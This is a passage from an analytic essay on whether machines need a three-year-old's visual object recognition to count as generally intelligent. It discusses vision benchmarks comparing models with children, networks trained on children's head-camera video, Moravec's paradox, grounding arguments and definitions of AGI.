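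Tracking was the weakest ability for both models, as expected from the bins puzzle. Wang and colleagues suggest that cutting a picture into squares breaks up continuous lines, so a model jumps to a similar line nearby. With jigsaws, models tended to match colours and textures and neglect the shape of the edges. This resembles the texture bias of the ImageNet networks, although the tasks and programs are different.

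Some of the mistakes seem to happen because models answer from general knowledge instead of checking the picture. Given a picture of a cat with five legs, models often recognised the cat but answered that it had four legs. Newer models still have this problem. On VLMsAreBiased, a test in which the picture conflicts with what a model has learned, Zhan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored 46.2% without tools and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 62.2%.

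Wang and colleagues also report what they call a scaling law paradox, in which larger models did not consistently score higher. In the Qwen3-VL family, the score rose from 34.3 for the smallest model to 38.6 for the middle one, then fell to 36.3 for the largest. With 500 questions, chance alone could shift each score by about two points, so the fall may not be real. The lack of a clear gain from size is better supported, because two other families showed it too. But models have improved by other means. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 40.1 on the same questions, 27 points below GPT-5.

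*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison with children, has a much firmer human baseline, drawn from 309,108 answers by 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. Its six tasks cover mathematics, vocabulary, sentence comprehension, reasoning about other people's beliefs, completing grids of patterns, and mental rotation, in which the child sees a shape and decides which of two others is a rotated version of it and which is its mirror image.

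Software gave each child questions suited to his or her ability, so an older child might never see the easy ones. Tan and colleagues therefore couldn't simply count correct answers. They estimated an ability θ for each child and a difficulty δ for each question, using a model whose basic form is

probability of a correct answer = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

A child whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a child whose ability is one unit higher has about a 73% chance. The researchers also adjusted for lucky guesses. With these estimates of ability and difficulty, they could estimate how the children would have done on every question and compare that with how the models did.

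The models did well on vocabulary, sentences and mathematics. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics question correctly in one part of the analysis. On mental rotation, every model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and even the leading commercial models did not do well on grids of patterns. Tan and colleagues had resized all the pictures to 512 by 512 pixels, which may have lowered some scores, since resizing made such a difference on BabyVision. Resizing is less likely to explain the mental rotation scores, because that test uses simple shapes.

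Children and models also had difficulty with different tasks. Among the rotation puzzles, children did better with flat shapes, and models did better with solid ones. In mathematics, the children struggled with multiplication and fractions, while the models had the most trouble counting objects in a picture.

To compare mistakes, the researchers gave each model every question at least ten times, with the options in a different order, and recorded how often it chose each answer. They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of proportions is from another:

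*D* = sum over all the answers of *d* × log(*d* / *m*)

Here *d* is the share of children who chose an answer, and *m* is the share of the model's attempts in which it chose that answer. If half the children choose the right picture and half choose a tempting wrong one, a model that divides its answers in the same way has a divergence of zero. A model that is always right has a very large divergence, because it never makes the children's mistake. In mathematics and sentence understanding, small models tended to make the same mistakes as less able children, who were often younger, while large models were closer to more able children. Vocabulary showed no such pattern, so a model's vocabulary score is a poor guide to whether it confuses the same pictures as a child.

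### Naming objects

BabyVision and KidVis mostly measure tracing, counting and spatial reasoning. A model could fail nearly all of their puzzles and still recognise every object that a three-year-old knows. Chen and colleagues attribute failures on two of the hardest tasks, counting blocks and finding identical figures, to a poor grasp of how the parts of a scene fit together rather than to poor recognition.

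The vocabulary task in LEVANTE-bench comes closest to naming. The child hears a word and chooses the matching picture out of four, much as Yee and colleagues had toddlers pick a named toy out of three. It was one of the models' best tasks, and easier for them than the children's results would predict. Even very small models could do it. In Tan and colleagues' preliminary tests of how to word the questions, a version of Qwen with 0.8 billion weights chose correctly 71.8% of the time with plain wording and 84.1% with the most helpful wording, compared with 25% for guessing. With instructions to reason step by step and no other help, it scored only 48.2%, so a low score from a small model can simply mean that the wording didn't suit it.

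The task is a limited test of child-level recognition because the youngest children were five and it was designed to measure knowledge of words. Tan and colleagues did not set out to test whether a model that recognises a photograph of a kettle also recognises the kettle's outline, a drawing of it, or the same kettle on its side.

Some older recognition networks, trained on very large collections of pictures, matched people on distorted photographs and broken outlines, and did much better than earlier networks on ObjectNet's oddly placed objects. They weren't multimodal models, so their results don't necessarily apply to multimodal models. But multimodal models use similar methods for turning pictures into numbers, and most are also trained on very large collections of pictures, so the best of them probably recognise everyday objects at least as well as those networks did.

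For clear photographs of everyday things, premise 2 is probably no longer true of the best machines. Their trouble with tangled lines and mental rotation doesn't count against this, because three-year-olds also found many of the BabyVision puzzles hard. The conclusion is less certain for drawings and odd views, because BabyVision hardly tested naming, and LEVANTE-bench, which tested something close to it, had no three-year-olds. LEVANTE-bench's tasks came from a project whose organisers plan to extend them to children aged two to five, which would allow a more direct comparison.

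## Whether a machine must learn to see as a child does

The four premises concern what a machine can recognise and leave open how it learned. People who compare machines with children often also want the machine to learn from roughly what a child has seen and heard. A machine that recognises everything a three-year-old does could still fail this stricter standard.

At the start of the field, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed programming a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, so the program would be short. He suggested this because he wanted a machine that could pass for a person in a written conversation, and he reckoned that sixty programmers would need fifty years to write one by hand. The machine might have no eyes, he wrote, but Helen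 Keller, who was deaf and blind, showed that education works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate. He also mentioned a different plan, to buy the machine the best possible sense organs and name things for it, as people do for a child. He didn't know whether to start there or with chess, and thought researchers should try both.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that asking whether machines can think was useful and preferred to ask whether they can learn as well as three-year-olds (*What a Child Can Teach a Smart Computer*, 2015). In *Can Machines Ever Be As Smart As Three-Year-Olds?* (2015), she argued that they could not yet. Computers had begun to label internet pictures accurately, but only because millions of people had taken clear photographs of their cats and written "cat" underneath. The computers still needed enormous collections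 of these pictures, whereas a baby needs a few examples.

More data would not answer Gopnik's second objection. She wrote that learning from statistical patterns allows only limited generalisation, "whether you're a baby or a computer or a scientist". The astronomer Tycho Brahe could predict the positions of stars from his many observations, but Kepler's theory led to entirely new kinds of predictions. Preschoolers form theories too, and she thought nobody understood how they choose which ones to try. She added in MIT Technology Review that children partly choose their own evidence by exploring and experimenting.

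### How much a three-year-old has seen

Nobody has recorded a whole childhood, but a rough estimate is easy. If a child is awake for 12 hours a day, by her third birthday she has had

3 × 365 × 12 = 13,140 hours of sight

A child who is awake 12 hours a day has been awake for 13,140 hours by her third birthday. Small children often sleep more than 12 hours a day, so 11,000 may be closer. To compare the higher figure with a collection of photographs, we can count one new picture per second, which gives about 47 million pictures. Five per second would give about 237 million.

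The number of words a child hears is also uncertain. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates of two million to seven million words a year. Utterances in its recordings averaged six words, so a three-year-old would have heard 1 million to 3.5 million utterances.

| Learner | Pictures | Labels, captions or utterances |
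|---|---|---|
| Three-year-old (estimate) | 47 million at one per second | 1 to 3.5 million |
| ImageNet network of 2015 | 1.28 million | 1.28 million |
| CLIP, 2021 | 400 million | 400 million |

CLIP is a network from OpenAI that learned to match pictures from the web with their captions, and many multimodal models have used it or a similar network to process pictures. Today's leading models have probably trained on more captioned pictures than CLIP did.

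By this count the networks of 2015 had seen far fewer pictures than a three-year-old, and had received about as many labels as she had heard utterances. The usual complaint that machines need far more data than children therefore doesn't fit these networks. It fits CLIP better, since CLIP had at least 100 times as many captions as she had heard utterances. The data also differ greatly in quality, which these counts don't measure. Every ImageNet label names something in its picture, while a parent may say "where did you leave your shoes?" when no shoes are in sight. Most of the child's pictures also show the same few rooms.

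### Learning to see from a child's recordings

Researchers can test the stricter standard directly by training a network on what a child saw. They have most often used SAYCam, a set of videos from head cameras that three children wore for one or two hours a week between the ages of about six and 32 months. According to *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), the videos total about 500 hours.

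Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, used the video without the sound. An inductive bias is anything in a learner's design that makes it favour some conclusions over others. Their network had no built-in knowledge of objects. For each video frame, the software made several altered copies, for example by cropping the frame or changing its colours, and trained the network to give similar outputs for all of them. This training used no labels. The researchers then trained one simple layer on labelled pictures to test how well the network's output could be used to identify what the pictures showed.

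Across nine tests, the network trained on 194 hours of one child's recordings scored on average about 70% as high as the same design trained on all of ImageNet. An untrained network scored 19% as high. The recordings of the other two children gave 67% and 65%, so the result didn't depend on one unusual home. These percentages are relative scores, not the share of objects the network could name, and it couldn't name any until the researchers supplied labels.

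The network was weakest at separating an object from its background. It responded to backgrounds more than the ImageNet-trained network did, perhaps because it had seen each object in few places. Orhan and Lake also trained another kind of network to complete pictures from their top halves. This second network usually continued the colour and rough outline correctly, but it could not draw convincing legs on a dog.

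A newer method has done much better at finding objects. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours of video from BabyView, a larger collection recorded by 34 children. The network received one frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and had to fill in the rest of the later frame. The first frame shows what things look like, and the few pieces of the later one show how they have moved, so the network has to learn which parts of a scene move together.

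To get the network to pick out an object, the researchers shifted one small patch of a picture and recorded what else the network predicted would move. If they shift a piece of a cup, it should predict that the rest of the cup will move and the table will stay still. This method worked about as well as some programs trained on COCO photographs in which people had outlined the objects. Given two views of a scene, the network also judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy. A version trained on only 132 hours from one child did about as well on most of the tests.

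So a network can learn a good deal about objects from a small part of one childhood. But Aw and colleagues compared the network with other programs and assumed people would score close to 100%, so the tests don't show that it sees as well as a child. The tests also left out naming, which child-level recognition requires.

How much video a network would need to match people at recognition is very uncertain. Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, estimated that reaching human accuracy on ImageNet would take between a million and a billion years of video. Two years later, *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (2023) put it at 20,000 hours, provided that network size and image resolution also increased. That is 2.3 years of continuous video, as the paper reports it, or about four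 and a half years of 12-hour days. The later estimate extrapolates from experiments with at most 5,000 hours of video and a network a quarter of the size. The two estimates used similar methods but differ by a factor of several hundred thousand or more, so neither deserves much trust. Both are also estimates for matching an adult's score on ImageNet, not a three-year-old's.

### Learning names

Vong and colleagues tested whether a network could use the same child's experience to learn what words refer to. They used 61 hours of video, about 1% of his waking hours between six and 25 months, with transcripts of what people said. This gave 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances.

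One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists similar when the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and dissimilar otherwise. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, give the formula. If *s* is the similarity between a frame and an utterance, the probability that the frame belongs with that utterance is

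*p* = e^(*s*/τ) / (sum of e^(*s*/τ) over all the utterances in the batch)

where τ is a constant, here 0.07, that exaggerates small differences. Suppose there are four utterances. If the right one has a similarity of 0.5 and the others 0.3, the right one gets a probability of about 85%. Training then works as it does for an ordinary classifier, except that the only "label" is whatever someone happened to be saying.

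In the test, the network received a word such as "crib" and chose among four frames from the child's recordings, so guessing would score 25%. The network scored 61.6% on 22 common words. When the researchers trained it on frames paired with the wrong utterances, it scored 26.7%, so it had learned from the correct pairing of frames and utterances. CLIP scored only 66.7% on the same frames, many of which are hard to interpret.

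The network did much worse on clear photographs of single objects against a white background. On 64 categories whose names had all occurred in the recordings, it scored 34.7%, while CLIP scored 99.4%. Some of the words were rare, and "pizza" had come up only three times. But the network probably also did better on the first test partly because all the cribs and stairs in it came from the child's own surroundings, and it might not recognise other cribs. Yee and colleagues had the same doubt about toddlers who say "dog". Vong and Lake later trained a network on separate videos of the same child and got 57.1% on the original frames. This shows that the network hadn't simply memorised the test videos, but the videos still came from the same surroundings.

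Some of the network's mistakes came from the child's life. People mostly said "hand" while he was playing with sand, so the network linked the word to sand. A child has other clues, such as someone holding up a hand and wiggling it, or the feeling of his own hand.

### More footage and fewer repetitions

Scientific American quotes Brenden Lake, the senior researcher on the study of names, as saying that today's models don't need as much input as they get. Later results make this look optimistic about learning names. Vong and Lake transcribed the rest of the recordings with software and trained a separate network for each of the three children. The networks scored about 51%, 49% and 43% on 41 categories, so each child's recordings contained enough to learn some words. The lowest score came from the recordings of a child whose parents often talked to each other about things the camera couldn't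 see. But giving the first child's network about 3.5 times as much material raised its score on the original 22 words only to 63.2%.

In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) got a worse result from a larger collection. They trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of BabyView, and both scored close to chance on tests of nouns, adjectives and simple grammar. The same designs came close to CLIP when trained on a similar number of carefully captioned photographs, so the obstacle was apparently the loose connection between what children see and what they hear. To measure this connection, the researchers used CLIP to score how well each utterance matched its frame, then compared the scores with those of randomly shuffled pairs. On a scale where 0 means that real pairs match no better than shuffled ones, BabyView scored 0.012, instructional videos 0.193 and captioned photographs 0.916.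 CLIP learned from captions and may miss connections that a child would notice, but a second network, designed for video, also gave BabyView a very low score.

These results don't contradict the 61.6% that Vong and colleagues reported, because the tests differ so much. Vong and colleagues tested common things from one child's surroundings, while Lin and colleagues used new pictures and both common and rare words. Lin and colleagues' test is closer to child-level recognition, which includes recognizing unfamiliar examples.

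The networks also had an advantage no child has, since they went through the same recordings again and again in shuffled order. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argues that this makes any conclusion about children invalid. The amount of repetition partly supports his objection. If the network of Vong and colleagues used each of its 37,500 utterances once in every pass, 400 passes would have given it 15 million pairs of words and pictures, several times the number of utterances a three-year-old has heard.

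*Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried to answer this objection by playing the recordings once, in order. The scores are for choosing among four frames.

| How the network met the recordings | Score |
|---|---|
| 400 passes in shuffled order | 57.3% |
| One pass in order, with no review | 27.5% |
| One pass in order, with simple review of stored material | 36.4% |
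| One pass in order, with the new method | 43.4% |

The new method divides the video into events of about three minutes and trains on a mixture of new and stored material. It recovers about half of the drop in score that came from training without the 400 passes. But it stores up to 60% of the video and returns to each item about six times, and nobody knows whether a child's memory keeps such a complete record. When the method stored much less, the score dropped to 38.5%.

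Built-in assumptions about objects may help a little. *Objects Before Words* (2026) describes a method that marks out likely objects and follows them through the seconds around each utterance, then matches the words to those objects instead of the whole frame. This added 2.6 points to the score of Vong and colleagues' network. No published method of this kind has come close to a toddler's performance, although none has been trained on more than a small fraction of a toddler's experience.

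### Whether the way of learning matters

Gopnik's argument is the best reason to care how a machine learned. A test covers only some of what a machine will meet. When a child passes, adults expect her to cope with much else, because they know roughly how children learn and where they go wrong. They lack that knowledge about a network that learned from billions of captions. Its training data may have included pictures very like those in the test, in which case a high score is weak evidence that it can handle new ones. The uneven gains from practice puzzles for BabyVision fit this argument.

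The opposite view is that only the ability counts, however the machine acquired it. Turing's test works this way, since the judge considers the machine's answers and not how it learned to give them. On this view, anyone who worries that a machine will fail on new things should test it on new things. The experiment in Bern did this with distorted pictures. The best network had seen far more than any child, but that did not make its answers less correct.

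For the second premise, this view is right. The premise is about whether machines recognise what a three-year-old recognises, and a machine that passes a varied enough test meets that standard. How it learned matters more when nobody can say in advance what it will face, but even then it is only a clue to how it will perform. The Bern networks still made different mistakes from people, so their training did affect them in a way that didn't show in the average scores. But the network that Orhan and Lake trained on a child's own recordings depended more on backgrounds than one trained on ImageNet, so giving a machine a child's experience doesn't make it see like a child. If something in childhood explains why children generalise so well, it may be handling things and testing guesses more than what they see.

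A well-known reply to any comparison of hours is that evolution did part of the child's training. Her eyes and brain are the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, so a network with random weights starts far behind her. Turing allowed for this in his proposal by comparing the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped that experimenters would work faster than evolution. Researchers have in effect made such selections for decades by keeping the designs that scored well, so today's networks have a kind of inheritance too.

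How much the reply explains depends on what a child inherits. Aw and colleagues distinguish innate learning machinery from innate content, such as a concept of an object. Evolution could have supplied either, including an expectation that the parts of a thing move together. It can't have supplied knowledge of keys or telephones, which are too recent, yet a child learns those quickly. Aw and colleagues' network succeeded, which suggests that a learner can discover objects from video without starting with the concept of an object. But Orhan and Lake warn that a brain probably can't adjust itself the way their software adjusts a network's weights, so it might need more built in than a network does.

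If evolution supplies much of a child's ability to see, the billions of pictures used to train a modern network count less against it, because they may partly replace what a child inherits. Similarly, a two-year-old who recognises giraffes after seeing one drawing has already spent thousands of hours looking at things, so the fair comparison is with a machine that has already been trained. Such a machine can need far fewer examples to learn something new. When Vong and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of the visual part of their network, which had learned from the child's video, it scored 81.6% with all the available labels and 65.9% with one hundredth of them.

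Researchers can test whether a machine can learn something new after training without settling how it acquired that ability. They could invent an object that appears in no existing photograph, show a three-year-old and a machine one picture of it, and ask both to find it later among drawings, silhouettes and unusual views. Yee and colleagues' dax test was an easy version of this.

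## Whether general intelligence requires child-level vision

Premise 3 connects a fact about machines' vision to a conclusion about their intelligence. Supporters can defend it by citing how hard perception is to build, how concepts get their meaning, or how much human work involves seeing.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox. He thought the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement encode about a billion years of experience, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In his view, seeing feels effortless and is hard to copy because evolution has refined it for so long.

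If Moravec was right, a machine that reasons well has done only the easy part. Premise 3 follows only if the hard part is also necessary, and the paradox gives no reason to think it is. Flapping wings, for example, are much harder to build than fixed ones, but aeroplanes fly without them.

The observation itself is also doubtful. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, but researchers mostly discuss the ones they find interesting. They ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe or judging how bright a picture is, and tend to ignore tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts.

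An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 400 tasks: 100 easy for both, 100 hard for both, 100 easy only for people and 100 easy only for machines. Difficulty for people then tells us nothing about difficulty for machines, and the correlation is zero. Now suppose researchers discuss all 200 tasks on which people and machines differ, but only ten that are easy for both and ten that are hard for both. Among those 220 tasks, the correlation is

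(10 × 10 − 100 × 100) / (110 × 110) ≈ −0.82

Anyone who looked only at these tasks would see a strong paradox that the full set does not contain.

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) makes the more modest claim that difficulty for people is at best weakly related to difficulty for machines. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. A weak relation is easier to defend than a reversed one, but it supports premise 3 even less, because knowing that a skill is easy for a child would then barely help us predict how hard it is to build.

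Moravec also compared seeing and reasoning under unequal conditions. According to Narayanan, he was thinking of reasoning programs like STRIPS, a 1970s system that worked out how to stack blocks. These programs did well only in small, closed worlds with fixed rules, whereas a one-year-old sees in an open, unpredictable world. Reasoning in the open world turned out to be hard as well. Computer vision improved dramatically around 2012, once researchers began to train neural networks on graphics processors. The main ideas behind those networks already existed when Moravec published his book, so vision had seemed especially hard partly because researchers lacked computing power.

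### Concepts and the world

A second argument is that a machine can know what a word refers to only if it has perceived the thing and done something with it. A machine that has only read about cups knows which words people use near "cup", but it hasn't connected the word with actual cups. Philosophers and computer scientists call this connection grounding. In 2018 Brooks urged researchers to "ground everything in perception and action in the world". He gave AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as an example of a system without grounding, because it had no idea that it was playing a game, or that there were people or a world.

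In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, Brooks points out that writers leave out whatever they expect every reader to know, which is a reason to think that reading can't replace vision. He uses an example from Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who ask whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Hardly anyone writes down the answer. If books omit such knowledge, a machine that learns only from text will lack it and will misunderstand the books too.

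This prediction has not held up well. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, on ten abilities. GPT-4 got no points for vision or hearing because it could not process pictures or sound. It still got full marks for common sense, which the paper tests with questions such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. So text seems to contain much of what Brooks thought writers leave out, probably because some of the billions of sentences do state such everyday facts.

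A defender of grounding can reply that GPT-4 got this knowledge from people who had seen bottles break, and that it might fail where nobody had written about anything similar. GPT-4's score of zero out of ten for solving unfamiliar problems on the spot fits this reply. GPT-5, from 2025, scored seven, but it could also process pictures and differed from GPT-4 in many other ways, so the improvement doesn't show whether sight helped.

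Narayanan offers some support for grounding, even though he rejects Moravec's paradox. He speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a mind could learn without the abilities animals evolved over hundreds of millions of years. If he is right, a machine with no perception at all could never reason well.

That would still fall short of premise 3. Grounding requires some contact with the world, but neither the argument nor Brooks's slogan implies that this contact must be visual or reach the level of a three-year-old. Brooks wanted designs for intelligent beings "whether they live in the real world or in cyber space", and said each would have to understand the world it lived in. A program on a computer network could ground "file" and "server" in things it reads and changes. It would have little direct use for recognising chairs, although it might need to know about them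 to talk to people. Li's later work goes beyond naming objects. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a core goal of her company, World Labs, as spatial memory, such as knowing whether the refrigerator is to your left when you face the kitchen window.

### Work that involves seeing

The practical argument is that if an AGI must be able to do most of the intellectual work people do, and most of that work involves seeing, then a machine that can't see is not an AGI. Even office work takes place on screens, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that poor visual reasoning limits what AI agents can do in complicated software.

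Brooks imagines two artificial workers, a robot that looks after an elderly person at home and a program that plans services, such as the layout of a dialysis ward. He thinks both would fail at their jobs without human-like perception. Suppose the elderly person points and says, "That red one, over there!" Depending on the light, the robot's camera may not record the object as red. People correct for lighting without noticing, and Brooks reckons that human perception includes perhaps a hundred such tricks. A machine without them would keep misunderstanding the people it worked for.

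But work can involve seeing without requiring it. In the match against AlphaGo, Lee Sedol looked at the board, while people entered his moves into the program. Much office information exists as data before anyone displays it on a screen, so a program can read the data directly. Let *s* be the share of intellectual work that involves seeing and *r* the part of it for which there is no workable substitute. A machine without sight could then do at most

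1 − *s* × *r*

of all intellectual work. If *s* is 80% and *r* is 30%, that comes to 76%, which is still most of it. If *r* is 70%, it falls to 44%. The practical argument therefore depends on *r*, and supporters who point to the number of jobs that involve seeing have only estimated *s*.

Brooks has a fair answer to the AlphaGo example. He writes that 200 engineers supported the program by getting it processors, managing its software, feeding it moves and playing its moves on the board. If people have to look at things and report them to a machine, they are doing part of its job. That matters more when deciding whether to replace a worker than when deciding whether the machine is intelligent, since a manager who relies on other people's reports may still be doing the hardest thinking.

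A three-year-old's visual ability is also an odd benchmark for practical purposes. Examining an X-ray takes far more ability than a three-year-old has. Reading typed invoices takes much less, or at least a different ability, since three-year-olds can't read.

### People who have never seen

General intelligence does not require sight, because people blind from birth have it. They hold conversations, practise law, write software and prove theorems, but they would fail every part of a test that uses photographs, silhouettes and drawings. Helen Keller, whom Turing mentioned, is a less clear example because she could see and hear until she was 19 months old.

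The usual reply is that blind people learn about objects and space by touch. A blind child can tell a key from a spoon with her fingers, and learns that a cup has an inside and that a table continues beyond the part she is touching. Sighted people also recognize objects by touch. Brooks, for example, says he can pull his car keys out of his pocket without looking. On this view, general intelligence requires reliable knowledge of objects and how they are arranged, and sight is only the most common way to get it.

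This position is reasonable, but it replaces premise 3 with a different claim. If touch can substitute for vision, a machine could meet the requirement without being able to recognise photographs, and comparing its vision with a three-year-old's would no longer settle the question. The new claim is also harder to test, because there is no agreed way to compare how well a blind three-year-old and a machine understand a kitchen.

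It may be harder for machines to learn about objects by touch than by sight. The robot arms that Brooks programmed in 1977 had two parallel fingers that slid together and apart, and the hand his company sold in 2017 had the same basic design. Cameras are cheap, and there are billions of photographs to train on. Designers will therefore probably start with sight, even though people can learn about objects without it.

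Another objection is that blind people's brains evolved in ancestors who could see, so blindness shows that an individual can manage without sight, but not that intelligence could have arisen without it. This may be true of human evolution, but premise 3 concerns what a machine must be able to do. Engineers don't have to repeat that evolution if they can supply by other means whatever sight contributed to the human brain.

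### Strong at mathematics, weak at puzzles

Blind people can do without sight because they have other senses. Language models provide a different test of whether general intelligence requires child-level vision, since some do well at hard intellectual work but fail visual tasks that children find easy. Hendrycks and colleagues scored both models on the ten abilities as follows.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
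|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

Vision has four parts: perception (4 points), making pictures and videos (3), visual reasoning (2) and scanning a complicated scene (1). GPT-5 got two points each for perception and for making pictures and videos. It got none for visual reasoning, which includes rotating shapes mentally, or for scanning, which includes solving mazes. Models failed much the same tasks in the tests with children. The later GPT 5.3 showed the same contrast between mathematics and mental rotation in LEVANTE-bench.

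One could take this as a refutation of premise 3, since calculus is a clear example of intellectual work and GPT-5 does it well despite its poor vision. The case looks even stronger for the 2026 models that can solve research-level math problems.

Brooks's work suggests the opposite, that skill at mathematics is no sign of general intelligence. He recalls that in 1961 a program by James Slagle did better than MIT undergraduates on a first-year calculus exam. It was plain without a vision test that the program lacked general intelligence. GPT-5 has a much broader range of abilities, but it scored zero for storing long-term memories, so it too falls well short of a person for a reason unrelated to vision.

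Neither reading settles premise 3. Only a generally intelligent machine that lacked child-level recognition would refute it. GPT-5 isn't generally intelligent, at least by the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, and it may well have child-level recognition, because a model can lose its way in a maze and still recognise everyday objects as well as a small child does. Judging by these models, though, machines don't have to master a child's visual skills before they can do advanced mathematics, even if child-like abilities came first in human evolution, as Brooks conjectured.

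### What counts as AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues count a machine as an AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They score machines on ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

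This definition requires sight, because a machine without it can't reach 100%. Vision itself is worth ten points, and visual working memory is worth four. Two more points depend on connecting pictures with words or sounds. Naming objects in a slideshow, sketching designs, remembering a film and remembering a visual layout are worth one each. These add up to 20 points, so a machine that couldn't see but was perfect at everything else would score about 80%.

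A brilliant adult who had been blind from birth would lose roughly the same points. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the score for machines, not people, but the example shows that it measures resemblance to a sighted adult. They also leave out touch, saying they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors, so a machine that learned about objects the way a blind child does would get no credit for what it learned. But a camera is also a sensor, and it isn't obvious why interpreting a picture should count as thought while interpreting a surface by touch should not.

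Other researchers classify these abilities differently. The psychologist Kevin McGrew's version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, including touch, smell and body movement, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). The same paper reduces the ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues to two main components of thought, and assigns vision and hearing to neither.

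Child-level recognition is a small part of the score even where vision counts. The perception part covers five skills: recognising images, describing them, spotting what is wrong with them, describing short videos, and spotting what is wrong with those. If all five counted equally, recognising images would be worth 0.8 of a point out of 100. Its importance also depends on how one combines the scores. Adding them up lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this can mislead, since a machine with 90% overall and no long-term memory would be badly impaired. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit how well it runs.

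A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would fit that comparison better. A machine with ten out of ten for everything except vision, and one out of ten for vision, scores 91% by addition. By the geometric mean it scores

(10⁹ × 1)^(1/10) = 10^0.9 ≈ 7.9 out of 10

or 79%. If its vision score falls to zero, addition gives 90% and the geometric mean gives zero. Hendrycks and colleagues say themselves that other weightings could be reasonable, so nothing in the data on human abilities decides whether poor sight should cost a machine a little or everything.

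Some definitions don't mention abilities. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow products such as the iPhone also earn billions. Brooks wrote in 2017 that AGI research aims at autonomous agents that "operate much like beings in the world". Such an agent has to perceive the world somehow.

| Standard | Does it require sight? |
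|---|---|
| Match a well-educated adult on all ten abilities | Yes, and more than a three-year-old has |
| Operate much like a being in the world | It requires perception, for which sight is the usual means |
| Do most of the intellectual work people do | Only if much of that work has no substitute for sight |
| Pass for a person in a written conversation | No |
| Generate $100 billion in profit | No |

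Definitions of general intelligence limited to non-physical work don't require a machine to lift boxes or cut hair, but they can still require sight, because some non-physical work, such as graphic design and interpreting medical scans, is visual. Such a definition requires sight if it covers every non-physical occupation, but may not if it covers only most of them.

A machine can also matter a great deal without being an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that could do all AI research and development by itself and one that could plan and execute attacks on power grids. Neither description mentions sight. Even if poor vision shows that a machine isn't an AGI, the machine could still be dangerous, and people might have little time to prepare.

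### Performance and competence

Brooks made a child's object recognition a goal for AI, but he refused to let a test define it. He distinguishes performance, which is success at a particular task, from competence, which is the general ability that such success would indicate in a person. In 2017, he listed confusing the two as one of seven mistakes that lead people to expect too much of AI. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) considers it one of four that are particularly relevant to today's excitement about AI.

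People often infer competence from performance, and they are usually right. If a stranger in a foreign city gives you clear directions in your own language, you might also ask him how to pay on the bus. If a hardware store employee sends you to the garden tools for an electrical fitting, you ask someone else about bathroom fixtures. These guesses work because people's abilities go together in familiar ways.

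Labelling a picture and understanding it don't go together in a machine the way they do in a person. Someone who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee can also say what shape a Frisbee is and whether a three-month-old could play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the label but not the other answers. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, used the example of a program that correctly labelled a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy. He thought the program might give the same label to a grotesque collage of baby parts, because it had no way to check whether the eyes and feet were in possible places. It also couldn't work out where a robot should hold a bottle.

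Today's multimodal models can answer all of Brooks's questions about Frisbee, so part of this criticism is out of date. His distinction between performance and competence still applies to them, because answering those questions is another performance and doesn't show what else the models can do.

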